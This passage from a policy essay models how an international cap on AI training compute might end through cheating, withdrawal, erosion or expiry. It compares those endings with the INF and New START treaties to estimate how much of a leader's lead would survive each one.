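| Cheating with a tenth of the chips, found after 12 months | 15 | 19.5 | 7% | The leader's established developers, barely |
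| Withdrawal with 4 months' notice | 0 | 12 | 100% | The leader's established developers |
| Withdrawal without notice | 3 | 12 | 59% | The leader's established developers |
| Erosion, recognised after 24 months | 27 | 17.9 | None | The developers that used the loophole |
| Expiry on an agreed date | 0 | 12 | 100% | The leader's established developers |

If inspectors take seven months to find cheating on the scale of a whole national effort, the leader keeps a lead worth about two weeks of its normal work. If they take nine months, it loses its lead entirely. This is a worst case, because an effort that large would be very difficult to hide for that long. A programme with a tenth of the chips is more plausible. A tenth of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 would be about 0.9% of the world's AI compute, less than the 1.5% that *Introducing Plan A* says might escape tracking.

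The 7% of the gap left in that case assumes that the cheater keeps using only its hidden chips after the accusation. If it started using all its chips in month 12, only about 1% of the gap would remain when the leader restarted in month 15. But if a small programme also copies the leader's methods more slowly, about a quarter of the gap would remain even if the cheater did this.

If the cap is withdrawn without notice, the follower closes 41% of the gap in the three months of exposure, though these are only a quarter of the catch-up time. It catches up fastest at the start, when it has the most to copy.

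Erosion is slower than full-size cheating, so the leader has until almost month 15 to recognise it and still restart in time. The leader might well miss that date, since no single event marks the start of erosion. If the leader's developers used the same loophole and also worked at 40% of their normal speed, the follower would never overtake them. After 24 months the gap would shrink to about 42% of its original size, which at the leader's slower pace would still be a lead of about six months.

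Growing chip stocks would worsen every case of exposure. In Gan's model, a breakout that starts two years into a pause needs only 5.74 months to succeed. The leader would then have to find full-size cheating within about two and a half months, but it could still survive a withdrawal without notice.

### If the leader breaks the cap

A leader that breaks the cap has nobody to copy from, so it advances only through its own research. The compliant follower makes no progress, so the lead grows for as long as the follower is exposed. The next table gives the lead in months of the leader's work at full speed.

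| How the cap ends | Progress the leader makes while the follower is stopped (months) | Lead when the follower restarts (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size cheating, found after 7 months | 10 | 16 |
| Full-size cheating, found after 12 months | 15 | 21 |
| Cheating with a tenth of the chips, found after 12 months | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Withdrawal with 4 months' notice | 0 | 6 |
| Withdrawal without notice | 3 | 9 |
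| Erosion at 40% speed, recognised after 24 months | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| Expiry on an agreed date | 0 | 6 |

No ending shrinks the leader's lead, and the lead stays the same only if the follower has time to prepare. If 12 months of unanswered progress is decisive, as Gan's main example assumes for a leader's breakout, then only the full-size programme found after 12 months reaches that threshold. The erosion ending comes close, although it never involves a forbidden training run.

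The follower and the leader therefore have different reasons to want fast inspections. A leader can ignore a follower's covert programme for months without permanent loss, provided it restarts before the follower catches up. A follower loses ground from the first day of a leader's covert programme, though it can recover some of that ground after restarting, because a larger gap gives it more to copy. Under the constant-speed formula, a 16-month lead would shrink to about eight months within a year, if the leader had not already used it.

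### Cheating used to justify a withdrawal

The tables treat each ending separately, but two can occur together. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet, later Russian, land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States cited Russian cheating when it gave lawful notice of withdrawal.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how the treaty ended. American intelligence concluded that Russia had probably begun secretly developing the 9M729 missile by the mid-2000s, well before the United States publicly accused it in July 2014. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced treaty-compliant research on American missiles of the same range, along with economic measures against the companies that made the 9M729. On 2 February 2019 the United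 States suspended its participation and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

Because both sides stopped observing the treaty at once, the notice period gave neither protected time to prepare. The United States had already gained that time through lawful research that began almost 14 months before the notice. A government that suspected cheating under a compute cap could gain time in the same way by planning a large training run and preparing a data centre during the diplomatic dispute. In the worked example, cutting the restart delay from three months to one would let the leader keep 18% of its gap instead of 8%.

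Five years passed between the public accusation and the end of the treaty. The United States could tolerate the delay partly because the missile made little military difference. James Mattis, the defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". With the same delay under a compute cap, the follower in the worked example would have overtaken the leader about a year after the accusation, four years before the cap ended.

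The evidence also stayed in dispute. Brookings' *Don't Scrap the INF Treaty*, published before the State Department's finding, advised against immediate withdrawal, partly because officials would struggle to present convincing evidence without exposing intelligence sources and methods. It focused on the R-500 missile, but the State Department later said the offending missile was a different one. Outside experts could not judge the accusation well while the US government withheld the details.

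Russia offered in January 2019 to display the 9M729 if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. American officials refused and said a display of the missile's canister could not prove how far the missile flew. Inspectors at a data centre would have a similar problem if the accused state invited them in after the forbidden run had finished. They could not tell from idle chips what had been trained on them, though logs and power records might show it.

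### Suspension before expiry

Most inspections and data exchanges under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, ended three years before the treaty did. On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance because Russia was refusing inspections, the Arms Control Association reported. Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend participation. He cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*.

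Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits and continue to announce missile launches. However, NTI's *Risky Business* explains that Russia stopped allowing inspections, exchanging data twice a year and reporting where its weapons were.

Russia said it had suspended New START. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension "legally invalid", so in the US view Russia was still bound by the treaty and was violating it. From June 2023 the United States withheld detailed data about its own missiles. European Pravda's *US freezes cooperation with Russia under nuclear arms treaty, which Moscow suspended* (2023) quotes the department calling these countermeasures "proportionate" and "reversible". The United States still planned to publish its total numbers twice a year, according to the Arms Control Association.

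Without inspections, American officials became less sure of what Russia was doing. The US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not give details of Russia's total forces. According to Z102.3's *State Dept*, a news summary of the report, the department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the treaty's limits, but thought it "may have exceeded" the limit on deployed warheads.

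If a party suspended its participation in a compute cap in this way, the table's row for expiry would be misleading, because exposure is zero only if everyone obeys the cap until the agreed date. A follower that began full-size training on the day it expelled the inspectors would overtake a leader that was still stopped after a year, two years before the treaty expired. The leader could avoid most of this loss by treating the suspension as the warning. If it restarted within three months, it would keep 59% of the gap, the same as after a withdrawal without notice.

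The American response to Russia would have been too mild for that purpose, because it kept the United States under the limits. It made sense for nuclear weapons because a few extra warheads mattered little when each side could deploy 1,550. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that, before the suspension, the United States found that Russian non-compliance had not created a strategic imbalance. In AI, however, a few extra months of training could remove most of a lead.

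Countermeasures under a cap would also be harder to reverse. A government can delete a model's weights, but its researchers will remember how they built it. If a suspension might still be temporary, a government would do better to reserve chips and plan a training run without starting it, because those steps are reversible and shorten the restart delay.

### Erosion that governments later call cheating

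Some violations consist of steps that each look lawful. According to American intelligence, Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres. The treaty would have permitted those tests for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometres. By combining the two sets of tests, it developed a banned missile.

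A developer could break a compute cap in a similar way. It might obtain an exemption for a large medical model, then train the model further in several runs, each below the ceiling. This would look like erosion until another government noticed that the steps were connected. That government would then probably say the developer had been cheating from the start, and the developer's government would answer that it had followed the text.

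Objecting to the steps early matters more than naming them correctly. In the worked example, a leader that objected in month 12 and restarted in month 15 would keep about 5% of its gap. A leader that waited until month 24, when the full pattern was clear, would be overtaken.

A state that was losing from erosion might also look for a legal exit that doesn't require accusing anyone. Finke quotes Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a party leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis for their consent, and the change must radically transform what the treaty still requires of them. Finke finds it hard to predict which events would qualify, but suggests that a likely one is a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of building better AI than the signatories. Better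 algorithms would be a weak argument, since the drafters foresaw them and provided for lower limits.

### Which label governs the response

The head start from cheating depends on when the forbidden work began, but the legal label governments give it affects when a compliant state may respond. Suppose the leader discovers full-size cheating in month seven. If it treats the cheating as a material breach, it can use the three months allowed for objections to prepare and restart in month ten, with 8% of the gap left. If other states reject the accusation, it may have to leave through the exit clause. Under Finke's four-month notice period, it would be free in month 11, with 4% of the gap left. Under the MIRI draft's 12-month notice period, it would be free in month 19, seven months after the follower had drawn level.

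The United States avoided this choice in 2019 by suspending the INF Treaty and giving notice of withdrawal on the same day. Even if other states had rejected the suspension, it would have been free of the treaty six months later. A party to a compute cap could do the same, but this would make its exit look planned. It could also revoke the notice if the other side let inspectors resolve the dispute.

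Governments may still disagree about whether anything has happened that calls for a response. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* contrasts nuclear deterrence, in which radar can detect a launch and both sides know it, with AI, in which a panel of experts who disagree with each other would have to decide whether a dangerous advance had begun. A treaty can reduce this problem by tying responses to observable acts, such as expelling inspectors or refusing to declare a cluster. The compliant state could then respond without first proving the other state's motive.

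The MIRI draft's protective actions depend less on whether a state is classed as cheating or as having withdrawn, because other parties may take them in either case. But any government that took them would still have to persuade others that its evidence was credible.

### Whether the ending is only a symptom

A sceptic could accept these calculations but argue that the balance between the countries beforehand determines both how the cap ends and who leads afterwards. A follower that leaves openly with four months' notice gains nothing, because the leader is ready to restart and the whole gap remains. It can catch up only by cheating or by using a loophole that others overlook. A leader can leave openly and keep its lead, so it has less need for secrecy. If so, discovered cheating is mostly evidence that the cheater was behind.

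The INF case fits this argument in part. According to Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response*, Russian defence minister Sergei Ivanov reportedly asked his American counterpart in 2005 how he would view a Russian withdrawal. In 2007 Ivanov said the treaty had made Russia much weaker. If American intelligence is right, Russia was secretly developing the missile at about that time, although it could have left the treaty lawfully on six months' notice. The United States later left openly. North Korea is harder to fit because it was far behind the nuclear powers and both cheated and gave notice.

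Friedman makes a related argument about Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Inspectors can establish whether a state has broken a rule, but they cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rules as relative power shifts. Washington would not accept a deal that let China catch up, and Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Whichever government came to regret the terms would then find a way out.

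Gan's payoffs also suggest that the weaker side has more reason to cheat. If the leader expects 60% of strategic control after a race and the follower 40%, then by Gan's formulas inspectors need a 43% chance of timely detection to deter the follower but only 17% to deter the leader. The follower has more to gain from a secret success because it expects less from an open race.

The worked example also supports the sceptic, because the gap tends to return to its old size. If the leader restarts at its former speed, half of the lost gap comes back in about five months. In every case of cheating and erosion in the first table, the leader would have regained 77% to 81% of its original gap a year after the restart. The full-size cheater discovered after 12 months would be ahead for less than four months in total.

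#### The leader that waits and still wins

The sceptic has a stronger example in Gan's more detailed model, the case mentioned earlier in which the leader waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the first day. The follower overtakes the leader in month 12, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6.

The leader can finish so quickly because its chips keep accumulating. Compute doubles every six months, so after 36 months the leader has 64 times as much. By the square-root rule, it does research eight times as fast at any given level of capability. Work that would have taken 18 months at the start of the pause then takes about 3.6 months.

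Gan does not give the follower's position after it overtakes the leader, but the model's equations imply it. By month 36 the follower would have covered about a fifth of the scale, while the leader was still at the bottom. The leader would pass the follower less than two months after restarting. Without the leader to learn from, the follower would have finished in about month 48.

The result depends heavily on how weak the follower is. Under the same equations, a follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, instead of Gan's 13%, would overtake in month nine and finish in about month 37, before the leader. The threshold for finishing first is roughly 23%. By the square-root rule, that corresponds to about 5% of the leader's compute, and ChinaTalk's estimate for top Chinese developers is about 6%. So on current figures, a leader that waited out a three-year pause while its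 rival cheated could lose the race.

#### What a temporary lead is worth

Even where the leader would win in the end, a follower might make use of its temporary lead. In Gan's simulation, the follower leads for almost 26 months and does not interfere with the leader's chips during that time. But a government with the strongest AI systems might use them for cyberattacks on its rival's data centres to delay the restart, or it might demand a new treaty on better terms. Gan notes that this follower's breakout would not be decisive if only arriving first mattered.

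Arms control experts also worry about temporary leads. After New START expired, the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reported a warning that Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, gave to a Senate committee. She said that if the United States ignored Russia's offer to keep the treaty's limits and began deploying more warheads, Russia could sprint ahead in loading warheads onto missiles. That lead might last only until American deployments caught up, but she still thought it a reason for caution.

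The ending hardly matters only if the final order is all that counts, the follower's own research stays weak, the leader keeps adding chips during the pause, and the follower does not disable those chips. For the ending to be decisive, a follower must be able to turn a brief lead into a lasting advantage before the leader recovers. In the worked example, it would have less than four months to do so after full-size cheating discovered in month 12, and about ten months after the erosion. If it could disable the leader's data centres in that time, the leader's larger chip stock would be much less useful.
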